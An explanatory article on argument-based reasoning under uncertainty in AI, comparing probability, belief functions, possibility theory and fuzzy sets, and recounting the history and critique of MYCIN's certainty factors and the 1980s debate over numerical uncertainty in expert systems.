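# Argument-based reasoning under uncertainty in AI, compared with probability, fuzzy sets, possibility theory and belief functions

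## Arguments, confidence labels and four ways to measure uncertainty

Argument-based reasoning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) for judging a claim that the known facts neither prove nor refute. Such a program collects reasons for and against the claim, marks each with its strength, and combines the marks into one verdict. Some medical expert systems worked roughly like this in the 1970s, logicians formalized the method in the 1990s, and some recent systems have language models write the arguments and score them. Probability theory is the best-established alternative, and belief functions, possibility theory and fuzzy sets are newer. All four theories use numbers between 0 and 1, but the numbers follow different rules and mean different things, so the meaning of a figure such as 0.7 attached to an argument depends on the theory used.

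### A patient with three arguments

In classical logic an argument is a proof, so if its premises are true, its conclusion is too. *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief* (Fox, 2003) uses the word for something weaker, a reason to believe a statement or to act in some way, which has "the form but not the force of a proof". John Fox worked on medical decision systems at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and an example from that laboratory will illustrate every method of combining labels. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 2013), first presented in 1993, describes an elderly patient who has recently lost weight. A doctor who knows that advanced cancer often presents this way has a reason to suspect it.

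The claim here is that the patient has cancer. The grounds are the facts about the patient, the medical rule that links them to cancer, and any assumptions the argument makes. The confidence label shows how strongly the grounds support the claim. To try out numerical labels, Fox and colleagues arbitrarily gave two arguments for cancer the values 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the argument from weight loss has the value 0.7 and the argument from age has 0.5.

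Their example includes no argument against cancer, but in much of medicine the evidence conflicts. Fox mentions the visibly ill patient whose routine test comes back normal. We can add a normal blood test to the example, giving an argument with label 0.4 that the patient does not have cancer.

| Claim | Grounds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | She has lost weight; unexplained weight loss points to cancer | 0.7 |
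| Cancer | She is elderly; cancer is commoner in old age | 0.5 |
| No cancer | Her blood test is normal; cancer often disturbs the test | 0.4 |

Labels can be symbols, words or numbers. Fox and colleagues call the set of permitted labels a dictionary. Their simplest dictionary has one label, a plus sign, which means only that the argument supports its claim. A richer dictionary adds a double plus for conclusive support and minus signs for opposition. Fox also allows whole numbers, and words such as "presumably" if someone defines them clearly.

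Aggregation, which some authors also call "flattening", combines the labels of all the arguments about a claim into one verdict. The verdict may come from a different dictionary than the labels. For example, a program that marks every supporting argument with a plus sign can report the number of plus signs. Counting works here because plus signs have no magnitude. If the labels are numbers such as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, whether one may count, add or multiply them depends on what they measure.

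This way of analysing an argument owes much to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. Toulmin thought that logicians had mistaken the strict syllogism, an untypical case, for the model of all reasoning. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the scheme with Toulmin's own example. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which justifies the step from data to claim, is the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The rule has exceptions, so the claim needs a qualifier, "presumably". These exceptions make up the rebuttal: Harry's parents may both have been aliens, or he may have become an American. The sixth element, the backing, consists of the statutes that support the warrant. Data and warrant together correspond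 to the grounds in the patient example, and the qualifier corresponds to the confidence label.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" covers two ways for an argument to fail, which later writers separated. Rebutting an argument means arguing against its claim, as the normal blood test does. Undercutting it means attacking the step from the grounds to the claim. For example, if the patient had been dieting, her weight loss is no longer much of a reason to suspect cancer, but the dieting is not evidence that she is healthy.

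### What 0.7 could mean

According to Fox and colleagues, many AI researchers questioned numerical methods altogether, partly because they were unsure how to interpret the numbers. The patient's labels can be interpreted in at least five ways.

The label could be a frequency, meaning that 70 of every 100 patients with such weight loss have cancer. Van Horn (2003) notes that orthodox statisticians accept no other kind of probability and apply the word only to events that can repeat. Under this reading, 0.7 and 0.5 describe two overlapping groups of patients, and neither figure determines what share of the patients in both groups have cancer. The opposing label becomes odd, because if 40 per cent of patients with a normal blood test are free of cancer, the other 60 per cent have it. The test would count against cancer only if more than 60 per cent of all patients had the disease.

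Bayesians also use probability to measure degrees of belief, which can concern a single patient. But a doctor has only one degree of belief in a claim at a time, so 0.7 and 0.5 cannot both be hers. At most, each could be the degree of belief she would have if she knew only that one fact about the patient.

A label might instead measure a change in belief. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the 1980s, complain that AI researchers had confused changes in belief with degrees of belief. A finding that raises the probability of a rare cancer from 0.001 to 0.02 is strong evidence, but the patient still almost certainly does not have that cancer. The label for the finding should then be high and the label for the conclusion low. This reading suits arguments well, since an argument is one contribution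 among several. The plain plus sign already has this meaning, since it marks an increase in confidence without specifying the amount.

A degree of truth measures how well a vague word fits, not how uncertain we are. A 74-year-old woman may be "elderly" to degree 0.7, and confirming her age with a birth certificate does not change that number.

Finally, 0.7 could be the reliability of the argument, meaning the chance that it holds for this patient. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, treats testimony this way. How much support it gives depends on how trustworthy the witness is and how good a view she had. If the argument fails, it gives no information about whether the patient has cancer. The remaining 0.3 is therefore not evidence that the patient is healthy, whereas a 0.7 probability of cancer implies a 0.3 probability of no cancer.

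### Probability and the odds form of Bayes' rule

A probability function gives every claim a number from 0 to 1, gives 1 to whatever must be true, and adds up over claims that exclude each other. A claim and its negation therefore always sum to 1. Write C for "the patient has cancer", ¬C for its negation, E for a piece of evidence, and P(C | E) for the probability of C given E. Bayes' rule is

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

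The same rule holds for ¬C. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

P(C | E) / P(¬C | E) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

The odds of a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, 5 in every 100 patients at a general practice have cancer, so the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Weight loss occurs in 40 per cent of patients with cancer and 5 per cent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 8. For a patient with weight loss, the odds of cancer become 8 to 19, a probability of about 0.30. At a specialist clinic where half of all patients have cancer, the same finding gives odds of 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89.

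The likelihood ratio is 8 in both places, so it behaves as a measure of change in belief, while the probabilities 0.30 and 0.89 measure the belief itself. An argument supports the claim if its ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. For example, if a blood test is normal in 30 per cent of patients with cancer and 60 per cent of those without it, the ratio is 0.5, so a normal result halves the odds of cancer.

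Multiplying the ratios of several findings is valid only if the findings are independent both among patients with cancer and among patients without it. In another paper from the 1980s, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (2013) found that the confidence labels in MYCIN, a medical expert system that did not use probabilities explicitly, implicitly rely on the same condition.

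### Belief functions

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the basis for belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned them into a general theory of evidence in 1976. Where probability spreads one unit of belief over single possibilities, a belief function can also place part of it on a set of possibilities without dividing it further. The amount m(A) placed directly on a set A is its mass. The masses sum to 1, and the empty set gets none. Two further quantities follow:

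Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie within A, and Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(¬A).

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the degree to which the evidence supports A. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is one minus the degree to which the evidence supports not-A.

Smith explains the idea with a detective who has six suspects, three of them women. A witness reports that a woman left the building. Suppose the detective assigns a mass of 0.6 to the set of three women on the strength of this report, and the other 0.4 to the set of all six suspects. Belief that a woman did it is then 0.6. Belief that a man did it is 0, with a plausibility of 0.4. Belief that Alice, one of the women, did it is also 0, because the witness did not single her out. A probability function would have to divide the 0.6 among the three women, but the testimony gives no basis for any division.

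The reliability reading of the patient's labels fits this theory. The argument from weight loss puts mass 0.7 on cancer and 0.3 on the set that contains both cancer and no cancer. Cancer has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1, while its absence has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. A formula called Dempster's rule combines the masses from independent arguments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* offers an interpretation of belief and plausibility as the lower and upper ends of a range of probabilities. Smith accepts the mathematics but thinks this interpretation misses the main point, that evidence can support a set of possibilities without supporting any particular member. If all the mass is assigned to single possibilities, the belief function is an ordinary probability function.

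### Possibility, necessity and degrees of truth

Possibility theory ranks how surprising things would be. The economist G. L. S. Shackle pioneered it with his degrees of potential surprise, and Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, arrived at it independently, according to Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025). Suppose that exactly one of three things explains the patient's weight loss, and that a doctor gives possibility 1 to cancer, 0.6 to a stomach ulcer and 0.3 to secret dieting. At least one case must have possibility 1, since some outcome has to be unsurprising. The possibility of a broader claim is the maximum over the cases that make it true, so "no cancer" has possibility 0.6. The necessity of a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its negation:

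N(cancer) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and N(no cancer) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, informally translates a possibility of 0.3 as a probability of at most 0.3. In the purely qualitative version of possibility theory, the numbers only rank claims, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well.

Dubois and Prade express "cancer is certain to degree 0.7" as the condition that the necessity of cancer is at least 0.7. The least restrictive possibility measure that satisfies this condition gives possibility 1 to cancer and 0.3 to its absence. The belief function gave the same values as plausibilities, so the two theories agree when there is only one argument. They differ when arguments conflict. In a consistent possibility measure, either a claim or its negation must have possibility 1, so the two cannot both have positive necessity. A belief function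 can give positive belief to both, as long as the two beliefs do not sum to more than 1. The labels 0.7 for cancer and 0.4 against it sum to 1.1, so a belief function could not keep both unchanged either.

Fuzzy sets deal with vagueness. A membership function gives the degree to which something belongs to a set without a sharp boundary. For "elderly", the degree might be 0 up to age 60 and rise evenly to 1 at age 80, so a 74-year-old patient would belong to degree 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such degrees of truth under the philosophy of language and degrees of belief under epistemology, though whether the same calculus can handle both has been disputed.

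A fuzzy membership function can also serve as a possibility measure. Someone who learns only that the patient is elderly could use the membership function for "elderly" to give possibility 0.7 to her being 74. This works tolerably for borderline ages but badly at the top of the scale, where 85 and 110 both get possibility 1 because both are fully elderly.

### How each theory represents ignorance

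Having no argument for or against cancer is different from knowing that the chance is even, as with a fair coin.

| Theory | Nothing known about the claim | Known even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation | The same |
| Belief functions | Belief 0 and plausibility 1 for both | Belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5 for both |
| Possibility theory | Possibility 1 and necessity 0 for both | The same |
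| Fuzzy sets | No value | No value |

The probability entry comes from the principle of indifference, which spreads belief evenly over the cases when nothing favours one of them. The result depends on how the cases are listed. Cancer gets 0.5 if the list is "cancer" and "no cancer", but a third if it is "cancer", "ulcer" and "dieting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a marble of unknown colour. A person who spreads belief evenly over all the colours becomes nearly certain that the marble is not blue, even though she knows nothing about its colour.

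Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, show that no choice of probabilities avoids the problem. Suppose that the open cases are cancer, ulcer and dieting, exactly one of which is true, and that every claim the evidence leaves undecided should get the same probability. "Cancer" and "no cancer" are both undecided, so each gets 0.5. By the same reasoning, "ulcer" and "dieting" also get 0.5, so the three cases sum to 1.5, when their probabilities must sum to 1. The argument is valid, but it assumes that equally unknown claims must have equal probabilities. A Bayesian can reply that "ulcer or dieting" covers more cases than "cancer" and so deserves more belief.

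Another complaint is that 0.5 stands both for ignorance and for knowledge of an even chance. The encyclopedia compares a misshapen coin from an archaeological dig with a Euro coin that long testing has shown to be fair. Both get 0.5 for heads. Some probabilists answer that the two beliefs respond differently to evidence, since a few tosses would shift the belief about the ancient coin a lot and the belief about the Euro hardly at all. That is true, but many people would think it reasonable to bet on the Euro and decline the same bet on the ancient coin before any toss, and this answer does not allow that. Others replace the single probability with a set of probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1 for the ancient coin and contains only 0.5 for the Euro.

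Belief functions distinguish the two coins without any added formalism. For the ancient coin, all the mass is assigned to the set {heads, tails}, while for the Euro each side gets 0.5. 1 − Bel(A) − Bel(¬A) measures how much the evidence leaves undecided, and it is 1 for the ancient coin and 0 for the Euro. Possibility theory expresses ignorance just as easily but has trouble with the Euro, because heads and tails are both entirely unsurprising. Both therefore get possibility 1, exactly as they would if nothing were known about the coin. Fuzzy membership does not address this distinction. A value of 0.5 for "elderly" describes a known borderline age, and a patient of unknown age has no value yet.

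Probability still has one considerable advantage because it fits directly into a developed theory of decision, which weights the benefit of each outcome by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other models of belief have nothing comparable. Dubois and Prade respond that believing and betting are separate activities and that degrees of belief need not be betting rates. One version of belief-function theory accordingly converts beliefs into probabilities only when someone has to act.

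A list of arguments can distinguish ignorance from conflict, but a verdict of 0.5 on its own could reflect either. A doctor with an empty list has yet to examine the patient. This patient's list contains three conflicting arguments, so the doctor may want to repeat the blood test. Fox and colleagues consider it desirable for a program to be able to hold arguments for contradictory conclusions at the same time, because medical opinions often contradict one another.

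## Certainty factors in medical expert systems, 1975 to 1986

In the 1970s, a Stanford team built MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for meningitis and blood infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules linking evidence to hypotheses. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the specialists who supplied the rules used words such as "suggests", so the program needed a way to weigh evidence for and against a hypothesis. The team first planned to use probabilities, but Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan instead developed their own measure, the certainty factor, and published it in 1975. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an encyclopedia article from around 1990, the certainty factor became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

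A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 attached to a rule. A positive factor means the evidence raises belief in the hypothesis, with 1 meaning proof. A negative factor means the evidence lowers that belief, with −1 meaning refutation, and a factor of 0 means the evidence makes no difference. In the patient example, weight loss and old age have factors of 0.7 and 0.5 for cancer. The normal blood test, which had label 0.4 for "no cancer", has a factor of −0.4 for cancer.

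### How MYCIN combined its rules

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a measure of belief (MB) for evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis, and a measure of disbelief (MD) for evidence that lowers it:

MB = [P(C | E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)] and MD = [P(C) − P(C | E)] / P(C).

If a finding raises the probability of cancer from 0.2 to 0.6, it removes half of the doubt (0.4 of 0.8), so the measure of belief (MB) is 0.5. If a finding lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, it removes half of the belief, so the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0.5. The certainty factor is MB minus MD. A few factors came from published statistics, but for most rules the experts chose a number.

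When one rule's conclusion was another rule's premise, MYCIN multiplied the factors. Suppose the patient is vague about her weight, so her report supports weight loss with a factor of only 0.8. The strength of the argument for cancer then drops from 0.7 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the evidence counted against the premise, the rule contributed nothing. When a premise had several conditions, MYCIN used the lowest of their factors if they were joined by "and" and the highest if they were joined by "or". It also disregarded premises with a factor of 0.2 or less, mainly to avoid pursuing weakly supported conclusions and asking the doctor pointless questions.

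Two positive factors x and y for the same hypothesis combine to

x + y − xy.

The patient's two arguments for cancer give 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.85. The first leaves a doubt of 0.3, and the second removes half of that. Two negative factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed. The total climbs quickly as rules are added, and ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each give 0.89. Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted that some fields would need a different formula, but they saw no serious trouble with the one in MYCIN.

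For conflicting evidence, the original program combined everything favourable into one MB and everything unfavourable into one MD, then subtracted. The patient would get 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45. Subtraction made a lone objection too powerful. Eight or nine favourable rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring MB to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of −0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. That is below the 0.2 threshold, so MYCIN would treat the hypothesis as unsupported. Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, replaced the subtraction with

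(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)).

The same conflict now gives 0.995, while two nearly balanced factors, 0.55 and −0.5, give only 0.1. For the patient, the result is (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75. The order of the arguments does not affect the result, so the program could store one running total for each hypothesis instead of separate totals for and against.

### The definitions did not fit the formulas

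Shortliffe and Buchanan offered their model as an alternative to probability. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) showed that much of it was probability theory with strong independence assumptions. The formula for favourable evidence follows from the definition of MB if the findings are independent in the whole population and among people without the disease. The formula for unfavourable evidence follows from the definition of MD if the findings are independent in the whole population and among people with the disease.

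The assumption that findings are independent in the whole population is the troublesome part, because people with a disease often have several of its signs together. Adams worked out how tightly this assumption restricts the numbers. Suppose that 1 patient in 11 has cancer and that weight loss has an MB of 0.7. Weight loss then multiplies the probability of cancer by eight, from 1/11 to 8/11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both overall and among cancer patients, its multiplier applies on top. Since no probability can exceed 1, that multiplier can be at most 11/8, which corresponds to an MB of less than 0.04. Old age, with an MB of 0.5, would multiply the probability by six and bring it to 48/11, or about 4.4. MBs of 0.7 and 0.5 are incompatible at any starting probability, because under these assumptions the two must sum to less than 1.

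Adams also objected to MYCIN's use of certainty factors to rank hypotheses. Evidence that raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 gives it a factor of 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, the second gets a factor of 0.75, although it is still less probable than the first. These factors correctly measure the change in belief, but a doctor deciding what to treat needs to know which hypothesis is more probable now.

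Heckerman showed that MYCIN's combining formula also disagrees with the original definitions of certainty factors when evidence conflicts. In his example, a hypothesis has an initial probability of 0.4, and two findings bear on it with factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Under the definitions, if the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable one comes first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order matters because the definitions measure positive evidence by the distance left to 1 and negative evidence by the distance left to 0. MYCIN's formula gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order, so it cannot follow from those definitions.

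### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman was a teaching assistant in Shortliffe's course in early 1985 when, as he recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023), it occurred to him that certainty factors might be likelihood ratios on a different scale. He set the original definitions aside and took as axioms the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted their numbers to have. For example, the order of the evidence should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, and a factor of 1 should mean proof. He added an axiom of his own, that equal and opposite factors should cancel, as they already did under MYCIN's formula. The 1986 analysis shows that every probabilistic quantity with these properties is a rescaled likelihood ratio. One rescaling reproduces the revised MYCIN formula exactly. With λ for the likelihood ratio, it is

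CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is below 1.

| Argument | Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 0.7 | 3.33 |
| Old age | 0.5 | 2 |
| Normal blood test | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.75 | 4 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to give 3.33 × 2 × 0.6 = 4, which converts to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the same figure MYCIN's formula gave. The match holds for other values too. For two favourable findings, 1 − x is 1/λ for the first and 1 − y is 1/λ for the second, so the product of the ratios corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. A similar calculation gives van Melle's formula for conflicting evidence. He had changed the program for practical reasons, but the change made it agree with Bayes' rule. The earlier subtraction gave 0.45 for this patient, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.8.

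Other rescalings also fit the axioms. The first one Heckerman tried was CF = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). Its combining formula stays close to MYCIN's, giving the patient 0.76 instead of 0.75. But her original certainty factors now stand for larger ratios, and the combined ratio is 7.3 instead of 4. Two programs could therefore give her nearly the same certainty factor but differ considerably in how much the evidence should change a doctor's belief.

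Heckerman wanted experts to answer a precise question. One method is to ask them to suppose that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and then estimate its probability after a particular finding. On his first scale, the certainty factor is twice this estimate minus 1, so an answer of 0.85 gives a factor of 0.7. The MYCIN team had asked vaguer questions, such as how strongly the expert believed the hypothesis given the evidence.

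### Belief mistaken for change in belief

A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, and a starting probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. The certainty factor is 0.75 in both cases.

Under the original definition, however, a factor of 0.75 raises a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 75 per cent. Shortliffe and Buchanan had noted in 1975 that when a hypothesis is improbable to begin with, its certainty factor is close to its probability given the evidence. Horvitz and Heckerman trace the confusion in MYCIN to this approximation, which encouraged the team to collect probabilities from the experts. The program then combined these probabilities as if they were changes in belief.

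In an invented example, half of all patients at a clinic have cancer, and a specialist is asked how strongly she believes that an elderly patient has it. Age makes no difference to the risk there, so she says 0.5. MYCIN's formula would treat her answer as evidence that doubles the odds of cancer. Ten irrelevant findings of this kind would produce a certainty factor of 0.999.

Horvitz and Heckerman give a more formal version of the objection. MYCIN's rules are modular, so a finding has the same factor whatever else the program already knows. If the factor were the probability of cancer given all the evidence so far, modularity would require that probability to be the same whatever the earlier evidence was, and no evidence could ever change it. They found the same fault in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should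 make a doctor consider a disease, which is roughly a question about the probability of the disease, but the program added up the ratings as if they measured changes in belief. The confusion was older than AI. In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had used "degree of confirmation" for both the probability of a hypothesis and the change in that probability, and he apologized for it in the second edition of his book.

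Buchanan and Shortliffe argue that the approximation is reasonable for MYCIN's main task, because when many organisms could be causing an infection and nothing is known yet, each is improbable. But they concede that MYCIN used the same factors for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start with a probability of at least one half.

They also admit that the numbers reflected more than the strength of the evidence. A factor of 0.2 could mean that a connection was weak, or that the rule's author was only 20 per cent sure it existed. Some factors also took into account how harmful a mistake would be. The rule about the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients had extra weight because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, although several other organisms can also infect burns. A factor like that may be useful for choosing a drug, but it could not be calculated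 as a likelihood ratio from the frequency of *Pseudomonas* infections.

The developers argued among themselves about the certainty factors. In February 1976 Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, was using factors as small as 0.05 and 0.1, expecting several of them together to pass the 0.2 threshold. Bill Clancey replied by email that nobody had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1, and that clues that made sense individually might make no sense together. Jan Aikins worried that specialists on the East Coast would reject whatever numbers Stanford chose. She thought that defining the numbers more strictly would only invite disagreement.

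### The price of independent rules

Adams required findings to be independent in the whole population, whereas the likelihood-ratio reading makes the usual assumption that they are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Independence among patients without the disease is very hard to meet when there are more than two possible diagnoses. For example, suppose the disease is cancer, and the patients without it are either ulcer patients or healthy dieters. Even if weight loss and anaemia are independent within each of these two groups, they will tend to occur together in the combined group if ulcers make both findings more likely than dieting does. Heckerman reports that the condition is "essentially impossible to satisfy" with several diagnoses, and MYCIN had to choose among many organisms.

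A simpler error is counting evidence with a common origin more than once. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports each say that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined factor is 0.875. The formula gives the same result if all three reporters relied on a single telephone interview, even though two of the reports then add almost nothing.

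Modular rules also have difficulty with undercutting. Heckerman imagines a burglar alarm that an earthquake can set off. One rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, and others lead from a radio newscast to an earthquake and from an earthquake to the alarm. MYCIN's multiplication would turn the newscast into evidence for a burglary, with a factor of about 0.94. But the newscast explains the alarm, so it should make a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that counts earthquakes against burglaries would not help, because it would lower the belief in a burglary even when nobody had heard the alarm. The patient who had been dieting raises the same problem. Her diet weakens the argument from weight loss to cancer, but a rule with a negative factor for dieting would also count against cancer in dieters who had lost no weight.

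Writing a separate rule for every combination of findings is possible but would require an enormous number of rules. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, instead recommends belief networks, which are graphs that show which claims depend directly on which others and attach probabilities to those dependencies. Shortliffe had helped to invent certainty factors but came to favour this probabilistic successor.

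### MYCIN against the specialists

Despite these faults, MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases that a physician unfamiliar with its rules had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

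The judges found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the faculty specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of a possible 80, and the best faculty member received 50. A majority of judges accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, and the treatment the patients had actually received was also accepted in seven. Neither MYCIN nor the hospital doctors ever failed to cover a treatable organism, but the doctors often prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs when one or none would have been enough.

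Yu and colleagues used only ten cases, chosen for variety, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the program would perform on ordinary patients. Blinding the judges made the comparison with the specialists fair. But the trial tested the whole program, including a body of knowledge about meningitis that Yu and colleagues describe as more comprehensive than most physicians', so it could not show how much the certainty factors contributed.

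Clancey and Greg Cooper investigated that question in 1979 with the same ten cases, in an experiment that Buchanan and Shortliffe describe. MYCIN stored certainty factors on a scale with 1,000 steps. Clancey and Cooper rounded the rules' factors to coarser scales and ran the cases again without changing the combining formula. The coarsest scale had two steps, so positive factors were rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1.

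| Steps on the scale | Cases with an unchanged list of organisms | Cases with unchanged treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

With certainty factors on a five-step scale, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three of the ten cases, but its recommended treatment changed in none. Even with a two-step scale, the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven cases.

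MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the formulas had little to combine. A single drug can also work against many organisms, so an error in the list of organisms need not affect the prescription. The good results in the trial are therefore weak evidence for the certainty-factor formulas. Buchanan and Shortliffe themselves would have doubted MYCIN's ability to pick the single best diagnosis by its highest certainty factor.

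## The dispute over numbers, 1983 to 1990

The builders of expert systems were uneasy about the numbers in their rules. Heckerman recalls that in the early 1980s Stanford taught its AI students that certainty factors were a better measure of uncertainty than probability. Other researchers wanted to avoid numerical measures and proposed programs that would record reasons, state assumptions or use carefully defined words. A small group of probabilists replied that probability could do everything these methods could, and over the next six years or so much of the field came to agree.

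### Four complaints about numbers

One complaint was that experts could not supply reliable numbers. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, discusses a rule for an investment adviser: if the client is in the 50 per cent income bracket and studies market trends, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for investing in high technology. An expert would readily state the rule but try to avoid committing to the 0.8. Experts' answers to the same question also varied with their mood and the day of the week. Most systems performed just as well when their designers changed the numbers by up to 30 per cent, so Doyle concluded that the numbers did not mean what they seemed to mean. But the same finding makes the expert's hesitation less serious, because a rough number is enough if 0.7 works as well as 0.8.

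Critics also said that probability needs vast amounts of data. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, attributes this belief to the frequency definition, which treats a probability as a ratio of observed cases. A hospital may never have seen another patient with the same symptoms, and so have no ratio to use, but a doctor can still have a degree of belief about the diagnosis. Where information is missing, Cheeseman recommends spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow, a principle called maximum entropy. If a ship is known only to be somewhere in the Atlantic, every square mile gets the same probability. Spreading the probability evenly over latitudes would give a different answer, but he thinks knowledge of the physical situation settles which to use. This works for the ship, but a list of diagnoses has no equivalent of the square mile, so the doctor must still supply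 starting probabilities from judgement.

The second complaint, about unclear meaning, came partly from MYCIN. An expert agreed that three findings gave streptococcus a probability of 0.7, but refused to accept that they were also evidence of strength 0.3 against it. MYCIN's developers saw this as a reason to measure evidence for and against separately. Cheeseman points out that the starting probability is missing. If it was 0.01, the findings raised the probability of streptococcus from 0.01 to 0.7 and lowered the probability of its absence from 0.99 to 0.3. The 0.3 is the doubt left after the findings, which are not evidence against streptococcus. The expert's unease was therefore more a reason to define the numbers properly than to abandon them.

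Numbers also seemed to leave out distinctions that people draw. Fox (1985) remarks that some sub-atomic particles plausibly remain undiscovered, and that the argument for this might be purely mathematical. A probability of 0.7 would not show whether it was based on such an argument or on observations. Cheeseman accepts an extra distinction only if it could change a decision or a prediction. Ignorance and a known even chance, for example, differ in how much further evidence would change the belief, and a probabilist can express that difference as a spread around the probability. Cheeseman thinks the spread matters only to someone who can gather more evidence. Doctors usually can, so the spread is important to them.

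The last complaint was that a number does not show the reasons behind it. An expert system could list the rules it had applied, but Doyle thought that such a list merely explained numbers with more numbers. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, recommends a ledger of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which are added where the ratios would be multiplied. In base 2, the ratios that matched the patient's certainty factors give +1.74 for weight loss, +1 for old age and −0.74 for the normal blood test. The total is 2, so the evidence multiplies the odds of cancer by four. The ledger shows which findings matter most, but not what could invalidate them.

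### Reasons in place of numbers

Paul Cohen and Milton Grinberg proposed in 1983 that programs should record the reasons for believing or doubting a conclusion instead of attaching a number to it. They called these records endorsements. As a simplified example, suppose that the patient reported her own weight loss and that the rule linking weight loss to cancer has few exceptions. When the program applies the rule, the conclusion "cancer" inherits two endorsements, "reported by the patient" and "rule with few exceptions". The opposite conclusion, drawn from the blood test, has the endorsements "laboratory measurement" and "rule with many exceptions".

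The program needs rules for ranking endorsements to choose between the two conclusions. A measurement might outrank a patient's report, and a rule with few exceptions might outrank one with many. Here each conclusion is ahead on one count, so the ranking can't settle the choice until someone decides which count matters more. The endorsements can still help determine what to do next. If an earlier weight is on file, weighing the patient would remove one of the weaknesses.

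Niblett's *Judgemental reasoning for expert systems* describes a similar working program at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. It handled travel expenses, and its "certainty" for a claim was the list of assumptions behind it. For example, John's entitlement to 120 guilders depended on the assumptions that his trip was in Holland, because he drove less than 300 kilometres, and that he did not travel by boat, because nothing suggested that he had. When the program combined claims, it joined their lists. If another line of reasoning assumed that the trip was abroad because it lasted more than three days, the program could detect the clash and reject the combination, which it could not have done by adding or multiplying two numbers.

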